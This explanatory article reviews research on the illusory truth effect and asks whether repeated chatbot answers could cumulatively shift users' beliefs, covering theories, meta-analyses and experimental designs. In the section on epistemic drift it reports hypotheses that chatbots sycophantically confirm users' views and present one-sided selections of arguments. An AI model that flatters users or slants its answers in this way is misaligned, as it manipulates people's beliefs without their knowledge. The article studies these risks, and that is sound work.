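# Repetition, the illusory truth effect and cumulative influence by AI systems

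## The claim that small AI effects add up through repetition

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and have studied it since the 1970s, mostly by having volunteers read trivia statements twice. They find it for both true and false statements. Since 2023, several researchers have suggested that repetition could have a similar or larger effect on people who use AI chatbots every day.

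The claim is that the small effects of individual AI answers add up. Suppose a woman asks the same chatbot about her city's rent control debate roughly once a week for a year, and its answers give slightly more space to the costs to builders than to the benefits to sitting tenants. No single answer changes her mind much, but according to the claim, each moves her a little, and by the end of the year she holds a view she would not have reached without the chatbot. If that is right, an experiment that measures one conversation will badly understate the influence of a year's use. Otherwise, the small effect it measures may be close to the total effect.

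### The 1977 experiment and the standard design

Research on the illusory truth effect began with a 1977 study by Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino. They gave college students sixty plausible statements, some true and some false, on matters the students were unlikely to know about, such as the year basketball became an Olympic sport. The students rated how true they thought each statement was on a scale from one to seven. They rated a second list two weeks later and a third two weeks after that. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and the other forty on each list were new. Average ratings of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the new ones stayed level.

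The gain lasted through a two-week gap, which lends some support to the claim about chatbots. The second repetition, though, added only a quarter as much as the first. Three sessions are too few to establish a curve, but any estimate that multiplies a small effect by fifty has to account for this drop.

Most later researchers cut the design down to two phases. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) describes an exposure phase, in which participants read or hear a set of statements, and a test phase, in which they judge the truth of a mixed set after some delay, generally half old and half new. Researchers can measure the effect between items by subtracting the average test rating of the new statements from that of the repeated ones. If the repeated statements average 4.6 and the new ones 4.2, the effect is 0.4. Because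 each participant rates both kinds, a tendency to give high ratings raises both averages and cancels out in the difference. Researchers can also measure the effect within items by subtracting each repeated statement's rating at exposure from its rating at test, but only if participants rated the statements at exposure.

Researchers have varied many other parts of the experiment. Henderson and colleagues cite studies with minutes, weeks or months between the phases, with implausible as well as plausible statements, and with facts that participants already knew. Other studies replaced the trivia with consumer testimonials, statements of opinion or false news stories. The effect appeared in all of these, and an older meta-analysis estimated it at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a unit explained below. But most studies still use trivia, and Henderson and colleagues treat whether the effect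 extends beyond the laboratory as an open question.

### Truth ratings, attitudes and actions

A truth rating is a person's judgment, on a scale or as a plain true or false, of whether a statement is true. The woman in the example might rate "Rent control reduces the number of flats to let" at five out of seven. That rating is distinct from her attitude, which is how far she supports or opposes the rent control measure on the ballot, and from her behaviour, such as voting, signing a petition or staying at home.

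A change in a voter's beliefs can easily leave her support for a policy or her vote unchanged. She may come to believe that rent control reduces the number of flats and still support it, because she cares more about her neighbours being able to stay where they are. Or she may turn against the measure and then forget to vote. A rise in truth ratings is only the first step in a possible chain from belief to support to voting, and the standard experiment doesn't measure the later steps.

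In an account published by Nieman Lab, researchers describe showing 172 people, overwhelmingly endorsers of climate science, a mixture of claims in line with the science, sceptic claims and claims about the weather. A single repetition made all three types of claim seem truer, even to participants who said they endorsed the scientific consensus and were highly concerned about climate change. A person can therefore find a sceptic claim slightly more believable on a second reading while describing herself as endorsing the consensus. Ratings of individual claims cannot show whether enough such claims would eventually change her position.

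### What "small" means in numbers

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had people read short historical summaries written by either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Wikipedia's editors, then asked for their opinions. On a scale from one (extremely conservative) to five (extremely liberal), readers of the default GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57 and readers of the Wikipedia summaries averaged 3.47.

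The raw difference is 0.1 of a point, which is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. Researchers therefore divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average, to get a standardised effect size, written d, g or simply SD. This allows rough comparisons between studies that use different scales, such as a seven-point scale and a hundred-point scale. Shu and colleagues report d = 0.14, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

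Other researchers prefer percentage points, which can mean two things. One is a distance on a scale from 0 to 100. The five-point scale has a range of four points, so a shift of 0.1 is 2.5 points out of 100. The other is a change in the share of people who favour something. If opinions follow a bell curve and exactly half of the Wikipedia readers favour some policy, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations would mean that about 56 in 100 chatbot readers favour it, a gain of nearly six percentage points. So 0.14, 2.5 and 6 can all describe the same result, and a careless comparison between two studies can make an effect look more than twice as large as it is, or less than half as large.

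The 0.1 is also an average difference between two groups of readers, not a change measured in any one reader. The phrase "each answer moves the user a little" describes that average, and a few people may have shifted a lot while the rest did not shift at all.

### What it is that repeats

Talk of "repetition" by a chatbot runs together at least three situations.

Laboratory experiments usually repeat a statement, either verbatim or only in gist. For example, "rent control reduces the number of flats to let" might return as "landlords leave the market when the city caps their rents". Either way, the reader gets no new reason to believe the claim, so a rise in its truth rating looks like an error. A language model composes each answer afresh, usually with some random variation in wording, so a chatbot user will more often see the gist again than the exact sentence.

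A chatbot can also support the same conclusion with new arguments each time. In March its answer about rent caps might cite building permits, in June repairs that landlords put off, and in September a city that repealed its caps. If these are good reasons, the user should change her mind. The shift may be large and lasting, but it is ordinary persuasion, and the illusory truth effect is poor evidence for or against it. The selection of arguments could still be a problem, because fifty sound arguments for one side, with the other side's left out, will mislead a reader who takes them for a fair sample.

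A user may also consult the same source about many subjects, such as a rash, a tax form, her daughter's homework and occasionally rent. She rarely sees the same claim about rent repeated, but her trust in the source may grow with every tax form it gets right, and she may then give more weight to its next answer about rent. Or the answers on different subjects may share a slant, which she picks up without ever seeing the same claim twice.

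### Who has made the claim for AI

In 2023 Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation published a short article in *Science* on how AI models could distort human beliefs. They argued that the more often a person encounters a fabrication, the more strongly they come to believe it, even when it contradicts what they already knew, and that building generative models into search engines and phones would almost certainly increase this exposure. Their evidence for the effect of repetition came from psychological research that did not involve chatbots. They applied the same argument to bias, using the example of judges who rely on a risk-assessment tool. If the tool gives Black defendants higher scores than white defendants with identical records, the judges may absorb the pattern over many cases and continue to apply it after the tool is gone. In this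 example, the repetition comes from one source assessing many different cases, and the outcome is a decision rather than belief in a repeated claim.

Kidd and Birhane's warning came early, before there was much to test it on. They argued that people ask chatbots questions when they are uncertain and most open to an answer, and that once they have one, they give later evidence less weight. If so, a wrong first answer would be hard to dislodge, but the tenth answer on the same subject should add very little because the person would already have stopped wondering.

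The general argument appeared in *Science*, and experiments with AI systems followed. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes how people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves. This effect is on people's habits of judgment, so it is closer to the case of the judges than to belief in a repeated sentence.

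Daniel Karell, the Yale sociologist who was senior author of the experiment on history summaries, made the claim most plainly in March 2026. Yale University's press release, *AI's hidden bias* (2026), quotes him as calling the effects modest and adding that they "could compound if somebody frequently engages with chatbots for factual information". He was more guarded later that month. In an interview with Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, he said the effects might accumulate over many uses, "but further research will be needed to determine this". The caution is warranted, because his team measured opinions directly after the reading and did not bring anyone back to read more.

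A group made up mostly of psychiatrists and researchers at King's College London has gone furthest in proposing how small effects might add up. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, published in *AI & Society* in August, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) use the term "epistemic drift" for gradual, cumulative shifts in what feels true or plausible over repeated interactions. They treat a chatbot's answers as testimony, to which each user gives more or less weight. Memory across sessions lets old themes return and grow. A stable persona makes the chatbot seem reliable. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what the user already says, steadily confirms the user's views. All of this should raise the weight the user gives to the next answer.

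Taken literally, this is a stronger claim than Karell's that small effects could pile up, because it implies that the fiftieth answer could move a user further than the fifth as she comes to trust the source more. Morrin and colleagues present the mechanism as a set of hypotheses and collected no data for the paper. They draw partly on clinical and press reports of people who developed delusions during long exchanges with chatbots, and they concede that heavy use may in some cases be a symptom of the developing illness. They also leave open the disputed question of whether the effects show up mainly within a single interaction or build over extended use.

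They add a separate worry, that slight shifts in very many users could change what a society takes for granted. That can happen without the effects adding up in any one person. If millions of people each ask once and shift by a tenth of a point, the average moves by a tenth of a point, which may be enough to change the result of a close vote. The claim about the woman and her fifty conversations requires the effects to add up within one person.

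### The premises

Her case depends on four premises, and the claim fails if any one of them does:

1. Recurrence: she meets the same claim, or the same lean, again and again.
2. Increment: each further meeting adds something to what the earlier ones did.
3. Retention: enough of each gain lasts until the next meeting.
4. Transfer: a rise in how true the claim seems becomes a change in her attitude, or in what she does.

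The claim that small AI effects add up assumes that a user meets the same lean repeatedly, which may not happen. A tenant who consults a chatbot every week might ask about evictions one week and mortgage rates the next. The company behind the chatbot may change the model in the middle of the year, and the lean may change with it. If the chatbot is sycophantic, it repeats her own opinion back to her each week, which could harden that opinion but would be unlikely to give her a new one. She also hears about rent control from neighbours, newspapers and her landlord, so the chatbot may account for only a small share of her total exposure to a claim about it, measured by how often and for how long she meets the claim.

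The effect of each repetition must shrink at some point. If every further reading added another 0.1 to the average of 3.47 in the history experiment, readers would reach "extremely liberal" after about fifteen more readings. The 1977 ratings suggest that the shrinking starts early, while Morrin and colleagues' account of growing trust implies that it starts later. Karell told Dolan that his team deliberately chose obscure events, and that famous ones would probably have produced no effect because people already hold firm views about them. This is another reason to expect the effect to shrink early. After a few months of asking about rent control, the woman is no longer new to the subject, so further answers may move her less.

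Retention is the share of an immediate effect that is still measurable after a stated time. An effect that disappears within six days won't build up in someone who uses the system once a week, no matter how long she continues. Accumulation is the combined effect of repeated exposures minus what fades between them.

Neither body of evidence shows whether the effects of repetition transfer to attitudes. Psychologists who study illusory truth have repeated statements many times, but they measured truth ratings. Shu and colleagues measured attitudes directly, but gave each person a single sitting. Applying either result to the woman's vote in December requires assuming that the repetition the psychologists studied would affect the outcome the AI researchers measured in the same way.

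## Theories of why repetition makes a statement seem true

Whether a chatbot's repeated answers can change a person's beliefs depends partly on why repetition makes a claim seem true. Psychologists have explained this illusory truth effect in three ways: familiar statements are easier to read, repetition builds links between ideas in memory, and people often remember a claim after forgetting where they met it. *The truth revisited*, a reanalysis of existing experiments, points out that these explanations all predict the basic effect. An experiment that repeats sentences word for word therefore can't show which one is right. The explanations make different predictions when a source rewords a claim, contradicts it or repeats it to refute it, as chatbots regularly do.

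### Ease read as a sign of truth

The most widely cited explanation is based on processing fluency, the ease with which a person reads and understands a statement. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*. People judge a claim partly by its content and partly by how easy it feels to process. They process a repeated claim faster than a new one. Because they notice the feeling of ease more readily than its cause, they treat that ease as information about the claim.

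A reader who first sees the statement "Rent control reduces the number of flats to let" has to stop and work out why a cap on rents would take flats off the market. The second time, she reads it without stopping. Well-argued claims and claims she already knows to be true are also easy to follow, and the ease feels much the same in each case. So the statement seems right, and she rates it five for truth where she would have rated a new one four.

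If repetition makes statements seem true by making them easier to process, statements that are easy to read for some other reason should also seem truer. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. The students judged a statement true more often when it appeared in a highly visible blue or red than when it appeared in a fainter green, yellow or light blue. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put this small effect at d = 0.13, compared with 0.49 for repetition in the meta-analysis they cite. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* reports that later tests of visual contrast have had mixed results. Legible print therefore has at best a weak effect compared with repetition. If ease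 explains the illusory truth effect, most of it probably comes from grasping the meaning more easily (conceptual fluency), and less from recognising the words on the screen.

### Experiments that reversed the effect

Christian Unkelbach, a psychologist at the University of Cologne, argued that the ease of processing a statement has no fixed meaning. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) describe ease as an available cue that people use to judge something they cannot observe directly. On this account, people use ease to judge truth because they have learned that statements that are easy to process tend to be true. If so, an experimenter should be able to teach them the opposite rule.

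*Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) trained participants to associate ease of reading with falsehood. Participants sorted obvious statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", into true and false, and learned after each answer whether they were right. All the true statements appeared in faint colours and all the false ones in strong colours, which were easier to read. When participants then judged difficult statements without feedback, they called the faint ones true more often. Participants trained on colour also judged new statements more likely to be true than ones they had already seen.

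Silva and colleagues doubted that training could so easily change how people respond to repetition. They gave one group of students the same kind of feedback, but based on repetition instead of colour. The students had already read every false statement in the training, and every true one was new. On the difficult statements afterwards, these students still answered "true" to about 62 per cent of the repeated ones and 54 per cent of the new ones. Training reversed the effect only in the group trained on colour.

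In a follow-up, Silva and colleagues trained students on colour alone and then varied both colour and repetition in the test. Students who had learned to distrust strong colours still judged repeated statements true more often than new ones, by about 74 per cent to 57. The gap was smaller in a comparison group who had learned the ordinary rule. The samples were small, with 45 students in the first experiment and 47 in the second, but the results suggest that Unkelbach's participants carried the lesson over from colour to repetition because only repetition varied in his test. Silva and colleagues think that a few minutes of feedback cannot undo an association that people have reinforced all their lives.

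People may also interpret familiarity differently when the question changes, even without training. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, showed 152 people a list of statements, then asked them whether each of the old statements and some new ones had been used as fake news on social media. They said yes to 56 per cent of the repeated statements and 41 per cent of the new ones. In a further experiment, people asked whether each statement was true said yes to 69 per cent of the repeated statements and 51 per cent of the new ones. Others, asked whether each statement was false, said yes to 40 per cent of the repeated statements and 48 per cent of the new ones.

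This pattern suggests that ease is not just a pleasant feeling that makes everything look better, because repetition increased accusations of fake news. Ease also doesn't seem to make people agree with whatever the experimenter asks, because repetition didn't increase "false" answers. Corneille and colleagues conclude that people interpret familiarity according to the setting, and that in most settings they take it as a sign of truth. A chatbot user asking a factual question is probably in such a setting.

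### When familiarity is a reasonable guide

Ian Begg and colleagues, who studied the effect in the early 1990s, saw no logical reason for repetition to affect a truth rating. Silva and colleagues collect arguments that there is one. Speakers mostly say what they believe, so people hear more true statements than false ones. A fact also has only one true version and many false ones, so the true version is more likely to come up again.

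Agreement between independent sources can make an answer much more likely to be right. Suppose a question has five possible answers, and each person gets it right 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the four wrong answers at random. If two people work it out independently, both will be right 36 times in 100, and both will pick the same wrong answer only 4 times in 100. When they agree, they are therefore right 36 times out of 40, or 90 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for one person alone.

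If the second person is only repeating what the first one said, the chance that the answer is right stays at 60 per cent. The answer feels equally familiar either way, because the listener still hears it twice. Familiarity misleads when people repeat a claim without checking it independently, as happens in advertising, propaganda and groups of friends who all read the same newspaper. Consulting one chatbot every week is much closer to hearing the same person twice. If the model has absorbed a mistake or a slant, it will tend to repeat it, and the tenth answer will be more familiar than the first but no better supported.

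Corneille and colleagues know of no data set that measures how often the things people hear are true. Their explanation requires only that people have come to associate familiarity with truth, whether or not the association is accurate. If people do form this association, they do so early, because the effect appears in children as young as five.

### Links between concepts in memory

In *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, Unkelbach and Rom (2017) propose that each part of a statement calls up what the reader already associates with it, which they call its references. The reader judges the statement true if it has enough references and they fit together. Repetition makes the statement seem truer by linking its references more coherently.

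*The illusory certainty* illustrates this with the statement "The California Condor is the world's largest bird of prey". A reader who knows that California has large birds of prey and that condors are big will lean towards "true" without knowing the answer, because those references fit the statement. If the statement were about the California Sparrow Hawk instead, the reader's references wouldn't fit.

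In Unkelbach and Rom's theory, when the tenant first reads that rent control reduces the number of flats to let, "rent control" brings to mind the council, the cap and her own landlord, and "flats to let" brings to mind listings and estate agents. She connects the two, perhaps through the idea of a landlord who sells up. When she reads the claim again, the connection is already there and the parts fit together at once, so the claim seems truer. Three of Unkelbach and Rom's five experiments showed that both the number of references and their coherence affect how true a repeated statement seems. In the fourth, people rated new statements truer if they shared references with statements they had already read. The fifth set up conditions in which the theory implies that repetition should have no effect.

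The referential account can be compatible with the fluency account. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* treats the referential account as an explanation of why repetition makes a statement easier to process. The two accounts differ mainly in what has to be repeated. If a vague sense of ease is enough to make a statement seem true, familiar words and topics might produce the effect, but if links between concepts matter, the same concepts have to recur in the same relation.

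### Remembering the claim and forgetting its source

An older explanation, from research on memory, is that people remember a claim for longer than they remember its source, and tend to treat what they remember as knowledge. In December the tenant remembers the idea that rent control reduces the number of flats, but has forgotten that it came from a chatbot in March. She may suppose that she read it in a newspaper or that everybody says it.

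Frederick Bacon's experiments in the 1970s fit this account. People rated statements truer if they thought they had seen them before, whether or not they had. In *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*, Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016) infer from this account that people who recognise where their sense of familiarity comes from may be able to discount it. They tested something close to this by telling some of their 113 students to judge carefully, with no other task, while others had to give a quick first impression or hold a string of letters and numbers in memory as they judged. Repetition raised ratings by 1.45 points on a seven-point scale across all the students, and by 1.03 among those who judged carefully with no memory task. In a second experiment, which used colour contrast, careful judgment reversed the effect. Careful thought seems to reduce the effect of repetition less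 than that of colour contrast, much as the reversal training did.

The forgetting explanation is hard to reconcile with the proposal by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues that a user gives a chatbot's answers more weight as her trust in it grows. Growing trust can make a claim more believable only if she remembers that it came from the chatbot. Forgetting the source has the largest effect when she has little trust in the chatbot, because her doubts about it fade while she still remembers the claim. Both could happen to the same user with different claims, but one experiment is unlikely to show both. The relevant evidence would come from experiments that vary the source.

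### A chatbot that rewords its answer every time

If a chatbot repeats a claim but never uses the same sentence twice, any part of the illusory truth effect that comes from recognising the words should disappear. Any part that comes from grasping the meaning should survive. The links between concepts should survive too, since "landlords leave the market when the city caps their rents" connects nearly the same ideas as "rent control reduces the supply of rental housing". Forgetting where a claim came from could even make rewording more effective, because a claim in new words may seem to come from a new source.

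All three accounts therefore allow the effect to survive paraphrase. Experiments mostly find that it does, but this does not favor one account over the others. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, consider the result consistent with both the fluency and the referential account.

Statements that the chatbot never made are a better test of these theories. In three experiments in *Illusory implications*, people saw a premise, such as the false claim that the Tour de France has been held every year since 1903, and were later asked about its implications, such as whether the race took place during the world wars. (It did not.) Exposure raised ratings of some statements and lowered ratings of others, depending on what the premise implied. Ease alone does not readily explain the lowered ratings, because familiarity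 should raise the ratings of every related statement. Coherence can explain them, since a statement that clashes with a stored one fits less well. The researchers favour a simpler explanation, that people believe what they are told by default.

If a chatbot remarks in passing that the city has never lifted its rent cap, the tenant could come to doubt a correct report that it did so in 2009. Her doubt would be a sensible conclusion from a false belief, and she would need to hear the claim only once. Some of a chatbot's influence that looks like an effect of repetition may come from ordinary trust in what it says.

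### A chatbot that contradicts itself

A chatbot might tell a user in March that rent control reduces the number of flats to let, and in June that it increases the number. The two claims share almost every word. If familiar words and concepts were enough to make a statement seem true, hearing the March claim should make the June claim seem truer, and a user who heard each claim several times should find both more believable.

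When two claims relate the same concepts inconsistently, the referential account predicts that the links between those concepts would conflict and neither claim should seem much truer. Ye and colleagues report Udry and Barber's argument that a repeated statement must keep the same meaning to seem truer, and that shared concepts do not help if the statements relate them inconsistently. This rules out the simplest version of the fluency account. A broader version is still possible, because a sentence that clashes with what the reader remembers may be harder to process. That version makes the same prediction here as the referential account.

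Ten chatbot answers about rent control amount to ten repetitions only if they support the same conclusion. If the chatbot leans towards builders in one conversation and towards tenants in the next, because its wording varies at random or because the user has framed her question differently, its answers should have little cumulative effect on her view.

### A chatbot that repeats a claim to refute it

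Chatbots often state a claim in order to reject it, as in "Some people say that rent control reduces the number of flats to let, but the evidence does not support this." On a simple fluency account, reading the claim again in this way should make it seem truer when the user next meets it on its own. On the forgetting account, the effect depends on how much time has passed, because the user still remembers the rejection that afternoon but months later may remember only the claim. The referential account allows a more lasting correction. Ye and colleagues suggest that a person who takes in a statement as false may store a link that counts against it, and repetition could then make the statement less believable.

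The evidence is divided on whether repetition makes a statement seem truer when people have been told it is false. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) list several studies in which it did. But when Ye and colleagues averaged the studies in which something marked a statement as false at first exposure, repeated statements were slightly less believable than new ones (g = −0.18), whereas they were more believable where nothing marked them (g = 0.43). Corrections that came after the statements had the largest effect (g = −1.12), while a simple "false" label had almost none. The results for corrections and for labels each rest on seven estimates or fewer, and the overall averages do not adjust for other differences between the studies.

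The most useful thing to vary would be the delay between refuting a claim and testing whether the user believes it. If the user forgets the rejection before the claim, a refutation that works on the day should fail some weeks later, whereas a stored link against the claim could last as long as the memory of the claim itself. Ye and colleagues note that judging a statement's truth on first reading weakens the later effect of repetition, but that this protection disappears after about two days. This related result favours the forgetting explanation.

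## Laboratory experiments with one repetition

The theories predict that a claim will seem truer the second time a person encounters it, but not how much truer. The best current estimate comes from a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that Ye and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026. They combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an average effect of g = 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

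Each of those effect sizes compares statements that participants had encountered once before with new ones. Ye and colleagues left out experiments that showed a statement several times before the test, and experiments that asked people whether they agreed with a statement instead of whether it was true. The 0.37 therefore applies only to the first repetition in the tenant's year of conversations, and only to how true she rates a statement.

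### Correcting for small studies

A plain average of the results would have been higher. Small studies give noisy estimates, which usually reach statistical significance only if they happen to be large. If journals prefer significant results and researchers leave the others unpublished, the published small studies will exaggerate the effect, while large studies will still be close to the true value. Ye and colleagues found this pattern in the literature, where less precise studies tended to report larger effects.

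They corrected for it with a method called PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error). The method fits a line through all the studies:

effect = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error)²

The standard error measures how far a study's estimate is likely to be from the true effect, so b₀ is the expected estimate from a study so large that it has no sampling error. Suppose b₀ is 0.37 and b₁ is 3. A small study with a standard error of 0.2 would then report 0.49 on average, and a large one with a standard error of 0.05 would report 0.38. The method treats the small study's extra 0.12 as an artefact and takes 0.37 as the effect.

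The correction can remove too much of the effect. Small studies may find larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as more carefully chosen statements, and the method cannot separate these from selective publication. Ye and colleagues also warn that it becomes less accurate when the true effect varies a lot between studies, as it does here.

The previous meta-analysis, by Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke (2010), covered 51 studies. They estimated the effect at 0.39 when they compared each statement's ratings before and after repetition, and at about 0.5 when they compared repeated statements with new ones. Ye and colleagues made only the second comparison, for which the estimate has fallen by about a quarter. The correction probably explains part of the fall, and newer studies with news headlines, which show smaller effects, may explain another part.

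Henderson and colleagues found a different sign of selection. Of the 129 studies in their catalogue that reported a test of the overall effect, 124 (96 per cent) reported finding it. If researchers had held back no results, the average study would have needed a 96 per cent chance of detecting the effect. They cite estimates that psychology studies usually have less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting the effects they test, and at 50 per cent only about 65 of the 129 would have found the effect.

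The comparison with psychology as a whole is a little unfair, because a design in which every participant rates both repeated and new statements is unusually sensitive. Jiang and colleagues calculated that 54 participants would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size estimated in 2010, and the laboratory studies in Henderson and colleagues' catalogue averaged 89. The unpublished studies also succeeded about as often as the published ones, whereas they would probably have succeeded less often if journals had been rejecting failed studies. But by the same calculation, detecting an effect of 0.37 would require nearly a hundred participants, and some studies had as few as 12. Researchers have probably held back some failed studies, though not enough to account for the whole effect.

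### Missing numbers and no published plan

Henderson and colleagues planned their own meta-analysis but abandoned it because the papers left out too much data. Of their 181 studies, 89 did not report how widely the ratings varied, which is needed to calculate a standardised effect. Dechêne and colleagues had the same problem and used a typical value from the studies that did report one. Henderson and colleagues object that studies with fuller reports may also have measured more precisely. If so, using their narrower spread would inflate the effects calculated for the rest.

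Ye and colleagues also estimated missing standard deviations for 136 effect sizes. For 282, they estimated the correlation between a participant's ratings of repeated and new statements, which the formula needs because the same people rate both. When they repeated the analysis with the lowest and highest values they had seen elsewhere, the average effect ranged only from 0.35 to 0.44. These estimates evidently matter less than Henderson and colleagues feared.

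The lack of preregistration is harder to check. Researchers who preregister a study publish their plan before they see the results, so they cannot pick the analysis that gives the answer they like. Ye and colleagues did not preregister their review or write a protocol for it, although they had many choices to make, such as dropping 27 of the 93 articles in Henderson and colleagues' catalogue and deciding how to group the rest. Most of the original researchers had not preregistered either, which is the main reason Ye and colleagues rated 139 of the 182 studies as raising some concern about bias. The effect in the other 43 studies was not significantly different.

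### How many points on a scale

Multiplying g by the standard deviation of the ratings converts it into points on the rating scale. In *That's just like, your opinion, man*, Riesthuis and Woods (2023) asked American adults to rate the truth of statements from one to seven. For most kinds of new statement, the standard deviation was between 0.9 and 1.3, so an effect of 0.37 is between a third and half a point. Someone who gives new statements an average of 4.0 would give repeated ones about 4.4.

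*The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* (Vellani, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) used a rating scale from 1 to 100. Ratings of new false statements about health had a standard deviation of about 12, so the meta-analytic average would predict that repetition raises ratings by between four and five points. The observed rise was 4.4 points. True statements scored about 34 points higher than false ones, so participants could mostly tell them apart, and one repetition closed only a small part of the gap.

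These standard deviations measure how much people's average ratings differ, and each average covers many statements. Ratings of a single statement vary more from person to person, so a shift of 0.4 of a point would be smaller relative to that variation.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The interval from 0.30 to 0.44 describes the uncertainty about the average, and individual results vary much more widely. Based on the variances that Ye and colleagues report, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45 around the average of 0.37. If the effects follow a bell curve, repetition made statements less believable in about one in five conditions. The study features that Ye and colleagues coded account for 37 per cent of the variance between studies.

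The averages for some of those features appear below. They are not adjusted for other differences between the studies, so a gap between two rows may have more than one cause.

| Feature | Condition | g | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Standard statements, mostly trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| | News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| | Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
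| Task at first exposure | Only reading or listening | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| | An unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| | Judging truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Time at first exposure | More than five seconds | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.63 | 92 |
| | Five seconds or less | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.52 | 77 |
| | Participant's own pace | 0.34 | 0.26 to 0.43 | 179 |
| Sign of truth at first exposure | Marked as true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
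| | No mark | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| | Marked as false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| Wording | Same words | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| | Same meaning in other words | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |

The effect for headlines is less than half the effect for standard statements. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers often take headlines from social media without checking that they are ambiguous, and that the look of a social media post may make readers wary. A chatbot's answer about rent control falls somewhere between headlines and standard statements. It covers a subject people argue about in the news, but it is written in plain, confident prose without the cues that may make readers wary of a post.

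Longer exposure seems to strengthen the effect, perhaps because people take a statement in more fully, but this result lost significance when Ye and colleagues replaced the missing data with other values. So did the advantage of marking a statement as true over leaving it unmarked. Doubtful wording has a clearer effect. Ye and colleagues report a significant decrease in the effect of repetition (g = −0.57) when a phrase such as "it is unlikely that" introduced a statement, although only seven effect sizes support this. A chatbot that hedges a weak claim in its first answer may therefore do less harm than one that states it flatly and hedges later.

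The effect of repetition did not differ significantly between true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33), or between online and laboratory experiments. It also did not differ significantly between experiments that showed the same people both repeated and new statements (0.38) and those that showed each group only one kind (0.17). But only five effect sizes came from separate groups, and their interval ran from −0.28 to 0.61. Some individual studies found a smaller effect with separate groups, perhaps because an easy statement stands out more among harder ones.

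### Rewording

The figure for rewording is the most relevant to chatbots, which seldom give the same answer twice in the same words. Reworded statements had an average effect of 0.63 across 16 effect sizes, compared with 0.36 for verbatim ones, but the difference was not significant after Ye and colleagues adjusted for other features. Rewording therefore does not clearly weaken the effect, but 16 estimates with such a wide interval cannot show that it strengthens it.

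Researchers have rarely tested rewording. Henderson and colleagues counted 148 studies that repeated statements word for word and only 8 that repeated the gist, although they think gist repetition is closer to how people meet information in daily life. The reworded statements in such experiments are usually single sentences with the same meaning. When the tenant's chatbot returns to rent control, it may repeat the claim in the fourth paragraph of a long answer, next to two qualifications and an example, and few experiments resemble this.

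The form of a sentence may matter more than its exact words. Ye and colleagues note that repetition did not reliably make headlines seem truer when they were phrased as questions. If the tenant types "Does rent control reduce the number of flats to let?" every few weeks, her own question may do little to persuade her that it does, whatever effect the answers have.

### Claims that people know to be false

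Most experiments use statements that participants are unlikely to know about. But Henderson and colleagues report that people in one test correctly answered 36 per cent of the questions on which a set of supposedly unknown statements was based, and that only 15 of the 181 studies checked what participants knew. Repetition might be expected to matter only when people don't know the answer, since someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean can reject "The Atlantic is the largest ocean" without relying on how the sentence feels.

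*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments on whether knowledge prevents the effect. In the first, the researchers estimated knowledge from norms collected in earlier research and from a test participants took after rating the statements. Repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what participants knew. Fazio and colleagues call this knowledge neglect, a failure to use knowledge in memory.

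The second experiment compared two models of how people decide whether a sentence is true. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and rely on how easy the sentence feels to process only if they find nothing. In the fluency-first model, they sometimes rely on that feeling without consulting what they know.

A simple version of each model shows how they differ. Let K be the probability that she recalls the relevant fact when she looks for it, F the probability that she relies on ease and answers "true", and G the probability that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. The probability that she calls a false statement true is then:

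- Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]
- Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose that K is 0.8, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. The knowledge-first model predicts that she calls the sentence about the Atlantic true 11 per cent of the time when it is new and 13 per cent when it is repeated. The fluency-first model predicts 19 per cent and 37 per cent. If she knows nothing about oceans, K is zero and both models predict 55 per cent for the new sentence and 65 per cent for the repeated one. Experiments can therefore distinguish the models with known falsehoods, where the predicted gains are 2 and 18 percentage points, but not with unknown trivia.

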